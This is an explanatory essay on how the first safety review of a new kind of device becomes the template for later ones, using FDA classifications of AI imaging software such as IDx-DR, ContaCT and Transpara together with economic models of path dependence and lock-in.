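# How the first evaluation of a novel AI system becomes the template for its successors

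## How a first safety review becomes the pattern for later ones

Before a company sells a new medical device, a utility starts up a new reactor or a developer releases a new AI model, someone usually checks whether it is safe. Familiar kinds of systems have accepted tests. A first-of-kind review is the first safety evaluation of a system that has no accepted test yet, so the reviewers must decide what to test, how to test it and what result counts as passing. Later reviewers often reuse these decisions as a template. They may also adopt the template's blind spots, which are the ways a system can cause harm that an evaluation cannot detect because of how it is designed.

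### One heart-imaging product and its regulation

A US regulation that took effect on 17 June 2026 began as the review of a single product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published it in the Federal Register as *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026). In September 2022, Caption Health asked the FDA to classify a program that estimates ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. The FDA authorized the program on 24 February 2023 and set requirements for it. More than three years later, it wrote those requirements into the Code of Federal Regulations, where they apply to every product of the same type.

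US device law explains why one company's file can matter to its competitors. It sorts devices into three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, the basic duties that apply to all devices. Class II devices must also meet special controls, binding requirements that FDA writes for one type of device. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, which requires the maker to show, with evidence about that device, that it is safe and effective. Any device that was not on the market before 28 May 1976 automatically starts in class III, whatever its risk, and stays there until FDA acts.

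The usual way out is 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker names a predicate, a device already legally on the market, and shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to it. Under the Act, the two devices must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the differences must raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

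The maker of a low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate can ask FDA for De Novo classification. FDA then reviews the device and creates a new regulatory classification for that type of device. Under the procedure Congress created in 1997, makers first had to file a 510(k) and wait for FDA to put the device in class III before they could ask. Since 2012 they have been able to ask directly.

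FDA reviewed Caption Health's software through the De Novo pathway and placed it in class II. The special controls require a maker to describe the algorithm and its training data, then test the software on independent data with enough cases from important subgroups to calculate confidence intervals for each. The label must describe the patients for whom the maker validated the software and the situations in which it may fail. Further controls cover updates, because the product came with a predetermined change control plan. FDA authorizes such a plan together with the device, and the maker may then make the changes it covers without a new submission. The maker must document those changes in advance, say how it will check them, and assess their risks.

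FDA lists measures that a maker might use, such as sensitivity or the Dice coefficient (a score for how well two outlines overlap), but sets no minimum score. Later makers inherit questions and methods without a numerical pass mark, so the comparison with a predicate has to serve as the threshold.

FDA wrote the controls to address three risks: inaccurate output, planned changes that make the output inaccurate, and users who misunderstand the changes. The regulation offers little beyond labelling against other harms, such as clinicians no longer checking a measurement because it is usually right. FDA says in the Federal Register that after a De Novo classification "the device can serve as a predicate for future devices of that type". The classification has had this effect since 2023, and the 2026 regulation only codified it. FDA says it based its decision on the information in Caption Health's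 request and mentions no later experience with the product.

The phrase about "different questions" in the equivalence test is a real safeguard, because a later device that plainly raises a new safety question should fail the test and go through a fuller review. But someone has to notice the new question, and a reviewer who is comparing the device with its predecessor starts from the questions asked about the predecessor and may miss it.

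### Three routes from one review to the next

The Caption Health order is an example of legal precedent, in which FDA's decision about one device has legal consequences for others. FDA had earlier used the same procedure for IDx-DR, the first AI system it authorized to diagnose without a clinician.

A review's methods can also spread through a standard that a law cites. An expert committee turns a way of testing into a written standard, and legislators or regulators then give some legal benefit to products that follow it. In the European Union, for instance, products that follow a harmonised standard requested by the Commission are presumed to comply with the law. A company may be allowed to prove its product safe in another way, but it then has to persuade the authorities that this way is good enough, which most companies would rather avoid.

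Even when no law requires a test, developers may run it because others did and readers expect to see the result. The dangerous-capability evaluations that accompanied OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 (tests of whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm) may have become a pattern this way. The habit is older in AI research, where benchmarks (fixed sets of test data with a scoring rule) can become standard more or less by accident.

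The "Lena" image, which engineers used for decades to test image-processing methods, is a well-known example of a test that became standard by accident. It comes from the centrefold of the November 1972 issue of *Playboy*. The most credible account, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), is that researchers needed a picture and someone happened to walk in with a recent copy. Nobody had argued that it was an especially good test. Once other people had published results on it, newcomers had a reason to use it too if they wanted to compare their methods with earlier ones.

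Several of the roughly 100 critical studies in their review describe the same process in machine learning. A benchmark often appears alongside a new model, and if the model becomes popular, the benchmark gets cited along with it, whether or not its makers meant it as a standard. Researchers then feel obliged to report scores on the dominant benchmarks even where a more specific test would suit the task better. One study of 3,765 benchmarks found that only a small minority were widely used. That figure alone is weak evidence of lock-in, since most of the others may not have been worth adopting.

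Established benchmarks also face pressure to change. Eriksson and colleagues describe saturation, in which models score so high on a benchmark that it can no longer distinguish them. Researchers who want to show progress then need a harder test. Safety tests probably don't face the same pressure. If every product passes a safety test, the makers have no commercial reason to look for a harder one, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether all the products are safe or the test is too easy.

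### What reuse is good for

Some of this copying has a good reason, because two results are comparable only if people obtained them in roughly the same way. If one heart-imaging program was tested on healthy volunteers and another on patients with heart failure, their error rates give a hospital little help in choosing between them. A regulator has the same difficulty when it tries to tell whether a type of device is getting better or worse.

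Designing a new test is also expensive, because it takes experts, data and time. One of FDA's stated reasons for the Caption Health classification is that it lowers regulatory burdens, since later makers can use 510(k) instead of repeating the De Novo process. A simpler review can get a useful device to patients sooner. A shared test also treats competitors alike. If FDA set new requirements for each applicant, a company would have trouble predicting what it had to prove, and a rival with better connections might get an easier review.

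Repeated use can help people find the flaws in a test. When fifty products pass the same examination and several then fail in the same way in hospitals, the shared failure suggests a flaw in the examination. That flaw would be much harder to trace if the products had taken fifty different tests. It is therefore most useful to know how hard a template is to change once people have found a flaw in it.

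### How a small lead becomes permanent

Economists call a process path-dependent when its outcome depends on early events, because each step makes some later steps easier. Lock-in occurs when a practice persists after a better one is known and available, because switching is difficult. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed how path dependence can lead to lock-in when each technology improves as more people adopt it.

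The mechanism is easiest to follow in an earlier version, Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), in which two technologies compete for adopters. Half of the adopters prefer one technology and half prefer the other. They arrive in random order, and each chooses the technology worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. Nobody owns either technology, and nobody can delay choosing.

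Put safety tests in place of technologies. Half of all developers value test A at 10 and test B at 8, and the other half value them the other way round. Each earlier user adds 0.5 to the value of a test, because there are more published results to compare with and more reviewers who understand it. The first few developers follow their own taste. But a developer who leans towards B will choose A as soon as

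8 + 0.5 × (users of A) > 10 + 0.5 × (users of B),

which happens when A has more than four users more than B. Once A leads by five, everyone chooses A, and each new choice widens the lead. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a short technical restatement of the 1989 article, gives the general condition: the lead must exceed the gap between the dissenter's two starting values, divided by the gain per earlier user. Here that is 2 divided by 0.5.

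By symmetry, B wins if it gets five ahead first. Each test has an even chance at the start, and the winner depends only on the order in which developers arrive. If a developer faced with a tie follows personal taste, the contest takes an average of 25 choices to settle. Arthur contrasts this with the case in which earlier users add nothing to a technology's value. In that case, the accidents of arrival order average out, and each technology ends up with about half the market.

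Suppose someone improves B so that it is worth 3 more to everybody. If A and B had equal numbers of users, every developer would now prefer B, including those who used to lean towards A. Whether developers adopt B depends on when the improvement comes. The table assumes nobody has used B yet.

| A's lead when B improves | Choice of a developer who leaned to A | Choice of a developer who leaned to B | Result |
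| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | A (12.5 against 11) | B (13 against 10.5) | The contest reopens |
| 11 | A (15.5 against 11) | A (13.5 against 13) | A keeps every newcomer |
| 20 | A (20 against 11) | A (18 against 13) | A keeps every newcomer |

If A leads by five, the improvement undoes the lock-in. Developers split again until A's lead either grows to 11 or shrinks to one, and B has a 60% chance of winning. If A leads by 11 or more, the same improvement changes nobody's choice. At a lead of 20, B would have to improve by more than 8 to win over even the developers who liked it from the start, and by more than 12 to win over the rest.

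This fits Arthur's policy conclusion that a modest push at the outset can decide the result, while small subsidies do nothing once a market has locked in. He cautioned that it remained to be proven whether the model describes some part of the actual economy.

In the model, it makes sense for the newcomers, at least, to join the twenty developers in the bottom row of the table, even though they use the worse test. Both tests gain value at the same rate, so even if every newcomer chose B, they would never make up for the twenty users A already has. Switching is worthwhile only if the earlier work can move too, for instance if someone reruns the twenty old evaluations on test B. A newcomer would then get 21 or 23 from B instead of 20 or 18 from A, an average gain of 3. With a hundred developers still to come, rerunning the old evaluations is worthwhile if it costs less than 300 in total. With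 ten to come, the limit is 30, though A's persistence looks the same in both cases.

### The dispute over the keyboard

Economists have debated this point for decades, mostly using the typewriter as their example. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why keyboards still have the letter order that Christopher Sholes and the mechanics at Remington settled on in 1873. Sholes had rearranged the keys to stop the typebars from jamming. By the 1890s some machines didn't have this problem, and some of those had a more sensible layout, with a home row of ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. Yet the industry was then converging on QWERTY, even though there had been only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s.

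David's explanation has three parts. Typists had to know the layout of the machines they used, so employers chose keyboards that typists knew, and typists learned the ones employers owned. Costs fell for everyone as one layout spread. Retraining typists was expensive while refitting machines was becoming cheap, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. All three have counterparts in safety testing, where reviewers have learned particular methods, laboratories have built equipment for them, and old results are hard to convert.

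He went further and concluded that competition had fixed the industry on "the wrong system". He based this partly on US Navy experiments of the 1940s, according to which typists retrained on August Dvorak's rival layout would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis reexamined the typing experiments, ergonomics research and early keyboard contests, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Three ergonomics studies they cite found the Dvorak layout between 2% and about 6% faster. In a later survey, *Path Dependence* (1998), they add that Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak himself supervised the Navy study. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and defends QWERTY as a highly efficient adaptation to its users' needs. This evidence makes QWERTY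 a poor example of a serious mistake, but it leaves David's account of how a standard becomes entrenched largely intact.

The 1998 survey also separates three claims that people often conflate. An early choice may persist and do no harm. It may persist and prove regrettable, though nobody could have known better at the time and changing it now would cost too much. Or it may persist even though a better arrangement was known and feasible. Only the last is an avoidable failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis argue that nobody has documented a convincing case of it in private markets. They reserve the word "lock-in" for situations where switching would not cost much, a stricter definition than the one used here.

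They are optimistic about markets because they see a costly mistake as a business opportunity too. They take a numerical example from Arthur's 1989 article in which one technology is worth 10 to its first user and gains value slowly as more people adopt it, while a second is worth 4 and gains value three times as fast. Adopters all pick the first, which is worth 20 after a hundred adoptions, when the second would have been worth 34. But if someone owned the second technology, they could pay early users to adopt it and recover the money later. Adopters who knew these values in advance would also start with the second.

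Safety tests seem to be only partly protected in a similar way. Few people can get rich by owning a better safety test, and a company whose product passes the current one has little reason to pay for a test it might fail. The harm from a blind spot also tends to fall on patients or the public, who do not choose the test. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves say they are "less sanguine" about escape from lock-in where law develops out of earlier law. But they also report some evidence against pessimism from a study of how US states adopted statutes for limited liability companies. The states moved towards uniform rules, but the first version of a provision was not especially likely to prevail. A regulator can also require everyone to move at once, which no single adopter in Arthur's model can do.

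### When to write the standard

If early choices are the hardest to undo, one response is to delay them. Networking textbooks attribute a rule about this timing to David Clark, an MIT computer scientist who helped design the internet's protocols. Under this rule, a committee should write a standard after the initial burst of research into a new technology but before the later burst of large investment. If it writes the standard too early, it does not yet understand the subject and the standard is bad. Companies will ignore a standard that comes too late because they have already spent their money on incompatible approaches.

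Premature codification means fixing a test or requirement in a rule or standard before there is evidence that it measures what matters. The committees now writing AI test methods for European law have to worry about it, but waiting has drawbacks too. In *A Cloudy Crystal Ball*, the slides for a 1992 talk to internet engineers, Clark listed competing demands on a standards process, including moving quickly to "keep up with reality" and slowly to "leave time to think". He gave no formula for choosing between them. With a fast-moving technology, investment may arrive while the research is still going on, leaving no gap between the two in which to write a standard. A safety reviewer also cannot postpone testing a product until the science is ready. Someone has to approve the product, refuse it or hold it back, and others can immediately copy whatever method was used to decide.

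### Four questions for each case

Together, the Caption Health order and the economists' dispute suggest four things to find out about any safety test that outlived its first use.

1. What did later reviewers copy? FDA passed on questions and methods from the Caption Health review but no numerical threshold. Elsewhere people have copied a pass mark and forgotten the reasoning behind it, or copied only the general idea of running a certain kind of test.
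2. What could the test not detect? Eriksson and colleagues recount the case of a program that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy. It was in fact recognising chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition, and a test set full of already treated patients gave no hint of that.
3. When did people know? A flaw that nobody could have seen at the time is bad luck. If the flaw and a workable remedy were both in print for years while reviewers went on using the test, that is much stronger evidence of lock-in.
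4. What changed the test, if anything did? In Arthur's model a slightly better alternative is not enough once the lead is long. It takes a large improvement, a cheap way to convert old results or an authority that moves everyone together. In real cases one would also look for an accident, a lawsuit or a public scandal.

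## IDx-DR: the first AI authorized to diagnose without a clinician

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes get eye exams as often as doctors recommend.

IDx, a company in Coralville, Iowa, built IDx-DR so that a family doctor's office could screen patients for diabetic retinopathy. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye. The software checks whether the pictures are good enough, looks for signs such as small haemorrhages, and reports within seconds whether it detected "more than mild" retinopathy. Patients with a positive result should see an eye specialist. No clinician has to look at the photographs. The FDA authorized the product through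 the De Novo route on 11 April 2018.

### The trial

IDx had no predicate device to compare its system with, so it designed a trial with FDA's advice on the endpoints and statistics. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that ten primary care sites enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy in the first half of 2017. Partway through, the sites began seeking out people with poorly controlled blood sugar to make sure the trial included enough cases of retinopathy. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye operated the cameras after four hours of training. All the sites used the same camera model, the Topcon NW400.

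At the same visit, a certified photographer took much better images, including stereo photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina and an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which can reveal swelling. The images went to the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which had long graded eye images for drug trials. Three readers there scored the photographs on an established severity scale without knowing the software's output, and the majority decided. A patient had "more than mild" disease if the worse eye reached level 35 on the scale or showed macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina. An outside contractor locked the software before the trial and kept the results from IDx until the end.

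Of the 892 people who completed everything, 40 had no full grading from the reading centre and another 33 got no usable result from the software. That left 819. The software detected 173 of the 198 who had the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not, a specificity of 89.5%. (The journal article leads with 87.2% and 90.7%, which come from a statistical model; for specificity, it corrects for the deliberate recruitment of sicker patients.)

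FDA's decision summary lists performance thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. *IDx-DR*, an entry in the device database of the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, includes a copy of the summary. Both results were above the thresholds, but the formal test was only whether the trial could rule out a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 77.5%. The lower confidence limit for sensitivity was 81.1%, so the trial comfortably ruled out 75%, but the true value could still be somewhat below 85%.

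It was still a demanding trial. An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory image set. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the ten-point drop in the trial to better reference images, inexperienced photographers and less selected patients. If FDA had accepted the laboratory result, doctors would have bought the product expecting it to miss 3% of cases rather than 13%. They might have wanted it even at the higher miss rate, since ophthalmologists examining eyes by hand caught only 33%, 34% or 73% of cases in studies the same article cites.

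### What became law

FDA wrote the special controls for "retinal diagnostic software devices" into the Code of Federal Regulations in January 2022, as 21 CFR 886.1100. *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, in the government's online edition (eCFR), requires a maker to measure sensitivity, specificity and two predictive values (explained below), with a confidence interval for each. The maker must test the product under the conditions in which people will use it, and measure how much the results vary between users and between cameras. It must also provide a training programme and run human-factors tests of how the training affects users' performance. Other controls cover software documentation, cybersecurity, labelling and a protocol for deciding which later changes could affect safety.

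The regulation contains none of the trial's numbers and sets no minimum sensitivity, specificity or number of patients. It also doesn't mention a reading centre, OCT, or readers who don't know the software's answer. Read literally, it would let a maker report a sensitivity of 70%, measured against one local doctor's opinion. As with Caption Health's software, only the comparison with the predicate prevents this, because it brings in the parts of the first review that the regulation leaves out.

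FDA could have specified more in the retinal regulation. Its 2016 regulation for devices that detect strabismus (misaligned eyes), in the same part of the Code, requires a representative patient population and a "clearly defined reference standard". The retinal regulation has no equivalent phrase, which leaves room for both better and worse methods.

### What the successors copied

Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* lists seven more submissions of this type that FDA had cleared by July 2026. Four were updates of existing products. The other three were new competitors: EyeArt from Eyenuk, AEYE-DS from AEYE Health and iPredict-DR from iHealthScreen.

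| | IDx-DR (2018) | EyeArt (2020) | AEYE-DS (2022) | iPredict-DR (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People analysed | 819 | 655 | 462 | 871 |
| Reference standard | Wisconsin reading centre | Wisconsin reading centre | Independent reading centre | Wisconsin reading centre |
| Camera | Topcon NW400 | Two Canon CR-2 models | Topcon NW400 | iCare DRSPlus |
| Sensitivity | 87.4% | 92.9% | 93.0% | 85.6% |
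| Specificity | 89.5% | 85.6% | 91.4% | 91.8% |
| Share with the disease | 24% | 15.5% | 12.3% | 24.7% |
| Positive results that were correct | 72.7% | 54.4% | 60.2% | 77.3% |

EyeArt's percentages are calculated per eye rather than per patient, and are for its largest primary care group of 335 people. The AEYE-DS percentages are based on one photograph per eye.

All three newcomers ran a prospective trial and used a reading centre, though the regulation requires neither. AEYE-DS stayed especially close to the original. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* reports that its maker also used novice operators and the same camera, and classified each patient by the worse eye. In the summary that FDA (2026) published with the clearance, iHealthScreen says its product went through "the same methods utilized for the cleared predicate". That predicate was a 2021 update of IDx-DR which, according to Innolitics, relied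 on the original trial, so a product cleared in 2026 was measured indirectly against data from 2017.

EyeArt's history suggests that part of the template is older than IDx-DR and FDA's decision to authorize it. The summary in Innolitics' *EyeArt* explains that Eyenuk designed its trial to support a De Novo request, because no predicate existed when the trial began. Eyenuk still picked the same reading centre, severity scale and type of stereo photography as the IDx-DR trial, because both companies were drawing on decades of eye research.

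The precedent did change Eyenuk's analysis. The company reported on only 655 of its 915 eligible participants, so that the group would better match the product's intended use. It left out 122 people enrolled at retina clinics, 96 with a recorded history of retinopathy, 24 who were under 22 and 18 who had not completed the study. The remaining group was much more like the one in IDx-DR's study.

AEYE Health set stricter pass marks than IDx-DR's. Its lower confidence limits had to exceed 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. Those figures are the lower confidence limits in IDx-DR's decision summary (81.9% and 86.9%), rounded to whole numbers. IDx-DR's own sensitivity would have narrowly failed the new test. The match may be a coincidence, but it looks as though the first product's results became the next one's target.

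Even so, the new goals weren't binding. With two photographs per eye, AEYE-DS had a lower limit for specificity of 85.2%, short of its goal. Its maker argued that the shortfall would only lead to some unnecessary referrals, and FDA cleared both the one-photograph and two-photograph versions. iPredict-DR's lower limit for sensitivity was 80.3%, which would also have missed AEYE Health's goal. However, iPredict-DR's maker counted patients with ungradable reference images as diseased, which can lower the figure. FDA seems to judge each trial as a whole, taking earlier results into account.

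Updates need less evidence. FDA (2023) cleared a new version of EyeArt that added a camera, based on an accuracy analysis of 171 people whose images were again graded in Wisconsin. In 2024 FDA extended AEYE-DS to a handheld camera. IDx-DR's maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, has also tested a handheld version. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a 2023 trial at eight primary care sites, again designed with FDA's input, in which operators took only one picture of each eye. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports on three AEYE-DS trials with over 1,200 patients, which still compared the system's results with a reading centre's.

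On the whole, this looks like the spread of a good standard. The regulation did not stop newcomers from trying a cheap retrospective study on stored photographs, yet each one tested its product on several hundred new patients.

### The price of going first

A newcomer takes less risk by using a method FDA has already accepted than by proposing a new one. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), a study of high-risk medical devices by the economist Ariel Stern, found a related pattern. The first product of a kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in FDA's approval process than the products that followed it. The novelty of the technology had little to do with the delay. Approval was meaningfully faster where FDA had published objective guidelines, so much of the delay seems to come from working out what kind of evidence is needed.

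IDx-DR's official review time did not fit this pattern. FDA granted its request after 89 days, whereas iPredict-DR waited 220 days from receipt to clearance. But IDx-DR went through a different procedure from the devices Stern studied, and FDA had given it "breakthrough device" status, as *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* notes. The company had also discussed its endpoints with FDA well before it filed, so some of the first entrant's delay probably came before the official review began. The followers did not have to invent a trial and get FDA to agree to it.

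### A number that does not travel

One of the figures the regulation requires is the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. It matters a great deal to a doctor with a positive result on the screen. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, it depends directly on how common the disease is among the people tested:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × disease rate) ÷ [sensitivity × disease rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − disease rate)]

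Among 1,000 patients at roughly the trial's disease rate of 24%, IDx-DR detects about 210 of the 240 who have the disease and raises about 80 false alarms among the 760 who don't. So 210 of 290 positive results are correct, or 72%. Among 1,000 patients at a clinic where only 10% have the disease, the same software, with the same error rates, detects 87 of 100 cases and raises about 95 false alarms among the other 900, so only 48% of positive results are correct.

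The trial's disease rate was partly a result of its drive to recruit higher-risk patients. Of the 500 people who joined outside that drive, 97 (19%) had the disease. At that rate, about 67% of IDx-DR's positive results would be correct. The other products' trials also show, in real patients, that a smaller share of positive results is correct when the disease is less common. EyeArt was more sensitive than IDx-DR, but at ophthalmology clinics where 10.5% of eyes had the disease, only 37 of its 80 positive results (46%) were correct.

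The regulation requires a maker to put the trial's figure on the label along with a description of the patients. It doesn't require a table of the figure at other disease rates, which would be easy to add. FDA did not consider false alarms very harmful, because they send people to an examination they should be having every year anyway. That is fair for the individual patient, but if eye specialists are scarce, a clinic where half the referrals are unnecessary will lengthen the queue for people who are losing their sight. Negative results get more reliable as the disease gets rarer, with about 96% correct at the trial's rate and 98% or 99% at a rate of 10%.

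### Possible blind spots

An eye specialist checking for retinopathy may also notice glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, or macular degeneration, which damages the central retina. IDx-DR does not check for either. The reading centre saw enlarged optic cups, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 of the 819 participants, and the software flagged five of them. It also flagged 13 of the 26 participants with deposits or wasting that can indicate macular degeneration. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the people it did not flag may have had glaucoma. They defend the narrow scope by arguing that early detection has a proven benefit for retinopathy but not yet for these other diseases.

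FDA knew about this gap and required a warning on the label, but the trial could not measure how patients would behave. A patient who would never have seen a specialist is no worse off because the software does not check for glaucoma, but one who skips the annual examination after a negative result might be much worse off. FDA's risk assessment relied on patients continuing to see an eye professional as usual, which would catch other diseases and some of the missed retinopathy. But IDx-DR was put in family doctors' offices because most patients do not go for eye examinations. This seems to be the weakest point in the 2018 review, and the later products have the same narrow scope.

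The reference standard missed most cases of swelling at the centre of the retina. OCT found it in 19 participants, but the reading centre spotted it in only six of them from photographs. The trial still based its main result on the photographs and reported the OCT findings in a separate analysis. IDx-DR flagged 16 of the 19, but if a later product tested the same way had missed such patients, the failure could have gone unnoticed. The summary of EyeArt's 2020 trial describes grading from photographs only. By 2026 iPredict-DR's maker was using OCT in its main reference standard, so a successor improved on the template without any change in the law.

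Ungradable images are a problem because they tend to come from particular kinds of patients. Of the 73 people left out of IDx-DR's main analysis, 48% had clouded or ungradable lenses, compared with 10% of those analysed. Black participants made up 47% of those left out and 28% of those analysed. The article reports no significant difference by race, but in a simple comparison of those two shares, chance would rarely produce a gap this large (p of about 0.001). The software did not cause all of the exclusions, since more than half of the 73 were missing a reading-centre grade.

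Of the 33 people for whom IDx-DR could produce no result, ten had the disease. The system's sensitivity depends on what the clinic does with these patients. It falls from 87% to 83% if the ten count as missed, and rises to 88% if the clinic refers all 33, as the label advises when a retest isn't possible. Later makers have handled unreadable images more openly. Eyenuk's 2023 submission gives best-case and worst-case results for them, and iPredict-DR's output recommends a referral when the images are too poor.

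A correct referral saves a patient's sight only if the patient gets treated. The trial ended on the day the photographs were taken, and the regulation requires only a label warning that patients need follow-up care. There is some evidence that software in the clinic gets more people tested, which is still a step short of treatment. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, an engineering paper from around 2026 with a short survey of the field, cites a randomized trial in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%.

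Researchers have studied accuracy after deployment more, mostly by testing the software on images from routine care. Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*, ran an early version of EyeArt on 850,908 images from 101,710 consecutive visits to 404 primary care clinics and compared its answers with those of human graders. In England's national screening programme, EyeArt caught 95.7% of the cases that needed referral across 30,405 screening episodes, according to the same engineering survey. Both studies are far larger than any of the trials FDA relied on, but they depended on people also grading the images, and a clinic that uses the software as intended has no human graders.

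The special controls require a plan for changes to the software, but no periodic check of whether unchanged software still works as well on new patients. Reports of harm are a poor substitute for such a check, because a clinic that wrongly tells a patient there is no disease will usually not find out, and the patient may notice nothing for years. FDA's *TPLC*, a public page that collects reviews and adverse events for each device type, lists a single report for IDx-DR's type, from 2025. It mentions glaucoma and raised eye pressure, which fits the known gap but does not establish that the software did anything wrong. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* notes the maker's claim that more than 1,000 clinics have used IDx-DR, so one report is very few.

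## Radiology software: many products tested like a few early ones

Retinal screening has only a handful of AI products, while radiology has hundreds. Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, traced the ancestry of 98 programs that FDA had cleared by October 2023 to help doctors find abnormalities on scans, judge them, or decide which scans to look at first. For each program, they looked up the predicate, then that device's predicate, and so on until they reached a device that had none.

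All 67 of the triage products, which alert a doctor to an urgent scan, go back to ContaCT, a stroke alert from the company Viz.ai that FDA authorized in February 2018. All 25 of the products that help a doctor judge an abnormality go back either to QuantX, which FDA authorized in 2017 for breast lesions, or to OsteoDetect, which it authorized in 2018 for wrist fractures. The other six only mark suspicious spots, and descend from a lung-nodule detector of 2001. (Youssef and colleagues describe QuantX as mammography software, but the FDA file that Innolitics reproduces shows that it works on MRI scans.)

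### From a broken wrist to breast cancer

The Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical submitted its program Transpara to FDA in June 2018, about a month after the agency authorized OsteoDetect, a wrist-fracture detector. Transpara marks suspicious areas on mammograms and scores each examination from 1 to 10 for the likelihood of cancer. ScreenPoint named OsteoDetect as Transpara's predicate.

Innolitics' *K181704*, a copy of the file, includes ScreenPoint's argument. The company conceded that the two products look for different diseases, in different kinds of image, from different patients. But it argued that these differences raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness, because both products help a clinician find and assess an abnormality while reading an image, and the main risks of both are missed findings and false alarms. FDA cleared Transpara that November.

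The definition of the device type was broad enough to allow this. According to the eCFR, the class covers software that helps to detect and characterize "fracture, lesions, or other disease-specific findings" on medical images. Under this wording, reading a wrist X-ray and reading a mammogram count as the same intended use. If FDA had limited the class to broken bones, Transpara would have needed another predicate or a De Novo request of its own.

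Other companies then used Transpara as a predicate. Of the 25 diagnostic products in the two families, 17 were for breast lesions, and Youssef and colleagues found that the makers of about half of those claimed equivalence to Transpara. Only four products detected fractures, as OsteoDetect did, and one of these became the predicate for software that detects collapsed lungs. In the QuantX family, a program for breast ultrasound became the predicate for one that detects coronary artery disease on heart ultrasound.

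Transpara, ScreenPoint's breast software, took its legal status from OsteoDetect, another company's wrist software. Within six months of FDA's decision on OsteoDetect, ScreenPoint's summary also listed that decision among the standards the company followed in developing Transpara, alongside the international standards for risk management and medical software.

The special controls also require evidence that the software improves a doctor's reading. Makers usually provide this with a reader study, in which doctors interpret the same old images with and without the software. ScreenPoint had 14 radiologists read 240 mammography cases twice, at least a month apart. It measured accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen cancer case more suspicious than a randomly chosen case without cancer. The average AUC was 0.866 without the software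 and 0.886 with it. Innolitics' entries for QuantX and Koios DS for Breast, the ultrasound program, describe studies of the same kind.

| Product | Images | Readers | Cases | Gain in AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QuantX (2017) | Breast MRI | 19 | 111 | about 0.05 |
| Transpara (2018) | Mammograms | 14 | 240 | 0.020 |
| Koios DS for Breast (2019) | Breast ultrasound | 15 | 900 | 0.037 |

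This design is older than any of the three products. ScreenPoint followed FDA guidance from 2012, so some of what looks like copying from a predicate is common practice in the field, as it was with the retinal trials.

A known weakness of reader studies is that they include far too many sick patients. In ScreenPoint's study, 100 of the 240 cases had cancer, compared with about 5 in 1,000 in ordinary screening. When ScreenPoint tested the software alone, it put about 0.26 false marks on each image, or roughly one on a standard four-image examination. At that rate, a radiologist in the reader study would have seen two or three false marks for every woman with cancer. In a screening clinic the ratio would be about 200 to one, and a radiologist might well start ignoring the marks or recall too many healthy women. Makers have a good reason to enrich the sample, since a study with the natural rate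 of cancer would need about 20,000 cases to include 100 women with cancer. But an enriched study cannot show how radiologists will treat the software on a normal working day.

### What the triage test measures

ContaCT checks CT scans of the brain's arteries for a large vessel occlusion, a clot in one of the main arteries. If it finds a possible clot, it sends a message to a stroke specialist's phone. The usual radiologist still reads every scan.

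Innolitics' *DEN170073*, a copy of FDA's decision summary, describes a retrospective study of 300 scans from two US sites, about half of them with a clot. Viz.ai's software detected 87.8% of the clots and correctly left 89.6% of the other scans unflagged. Viz.ai had set performance goals for both figures in advance, but FDA blacked out the goals in the public version, so later makers can see what Viz.ai measured and how its software scored but not the scores it needed.

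Viz.ai also compared how quickly the software and the radiologist alerted the specialist to a clot. It had records of both the software's notification and the radiologist's call for 44 patients. The radiologist took 59 minutes on average and the software took 7. The comparison included only patients whose clots the software had found. FDA acknowledged that using this subset could bias the result, but considered a gap of 51 minutes too large for bias to explain.

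The study did not measure patient outcomes. For those, the FDA relied on published research, including an estimate that each minute saved before treatment gives a stroke patient an average of 4.2 more days of healthy life. If all 51 minutes came off the wait for treatment, each patient would gain about seven months. The actual gain may be smaller, because after the message reaches a phone, someone still has to read it, assemble a team and perhaps move the patient to another hospital.

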